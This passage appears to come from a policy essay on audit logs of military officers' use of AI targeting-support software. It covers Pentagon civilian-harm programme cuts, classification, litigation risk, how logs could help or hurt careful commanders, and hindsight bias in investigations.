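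The department's leaders reject the harsher reading. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied to the inspector general that the department was complying with the law because the centre still had full-time staff. At a hearing described in Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026), Army Secretary Dan Driscoll suggested that some of the disruption came from reorganisation. Colby's answer is weak because the statute gives the centre particular tasks, and employing nine people does not fulfil them. By August the department was considering partially restoring the programme, according to Rose and Allam's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026).

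### Secrecy, lawsuits and writing for the record

Armies have good reasons to keep these logs secret. One entry could reveal an informant or a tapped phone, and a store of 13,000 would be valuable to an enemy intelligence service. These risks are a reason to restrict access and keep the logs on the same classified network as the reports they cite, but not to go without logs. Outsiders will therefore seldom see them. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch told the commission that information about military AI has often come from journalists and whistleblowers rather than governments, and keeping logs would not by itself change that.

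Government lawyers may also worry about creating evidence against their own side. In the United States, the government can withhold state secrets from a civil suit, so a log is more likely to reach a court-martial than a bereaved family. The American armed forces already handle a similar problem after serious aircraft accidents. One team works only on preventing the next accident and can promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to punish them. A separate team investigates for legal purposes, and both teams can use the flight data. An army could similarly give both teams the log and reserve the confidential interviews for the safety team.

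Officers will behave differently once they know about the log. If superiors count viewing time, officers will leave pages open while they do something else. Some will type reassuring comments for a future investigator and have the real discussion by telephone. Others may avoid the tool, which is harmless if they read the reports themselves but very harmful if they use an unapproved chatbot instead.

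A more worrying effect is that officers may stop asking the model awkward questions. If an officer types "could this be a shelter?" and approves the strike anyway, a prosecutor can use the question to show that he was aware of the risk, so he might decide it is safer never to ask. Investigators can reduce this fear by looking at what an officer did after asking. If he read the answer and ordered another look at the building, he showed care, and his service should make clear that it will treat the question as evidence of that. He has much less claim to protection if he ignored a worrying answer.

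### Careful and careless commanders

In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove the commander's guilt. Without the log, it would probably fail to convict a careful commander and would often fail to convict a careless one. The log therefore does little for careful commanders and mainly helps the prosecution. This would change if courts adopted Cho's presumption of recklessness.

Records help careful commanders more outside court than in it, because a superior looking for someone to blame doesn't have to meet a criminal standard of proof. Mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had visibly read a scan twice, and a commander has a similar advantage if his log shows that he opened the reports and sent one nomination back. A message showing that his headquarters refused his request for more time would help him even more.

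But the log can make a careful commander look careless. Suppose he spent his 70 seconds on the phone with the intelligence officer, who assured him she had read all three reports. The log would record a short viewing time and no opened reports. The software should therefore let him note such a check in a few words, and investigators should ask about checks made outside the software before drawing conclusions.

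Hindsight can also bias an investigation, since almost any complete log contains something that looks like a warning once people have died. Investigators could reduce this bias by mixing the warehouse entry with nine from strikes that hit real depots and asking experienced officers to judge all ten without knowing the results. If the officers don't find that the warehouse commander took less care than the others, his service has little reason to single him out, though all ten commanders may have taken too little care.

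Who controls the log also matters, because a headquarters could release the entry showing that the commander took 70 seconds and withhold the order that gave him an hour for 40 nominations. The log should include the orders that set how much time officers have, and an officer under investigation should be able to see every entry about his own decisions.
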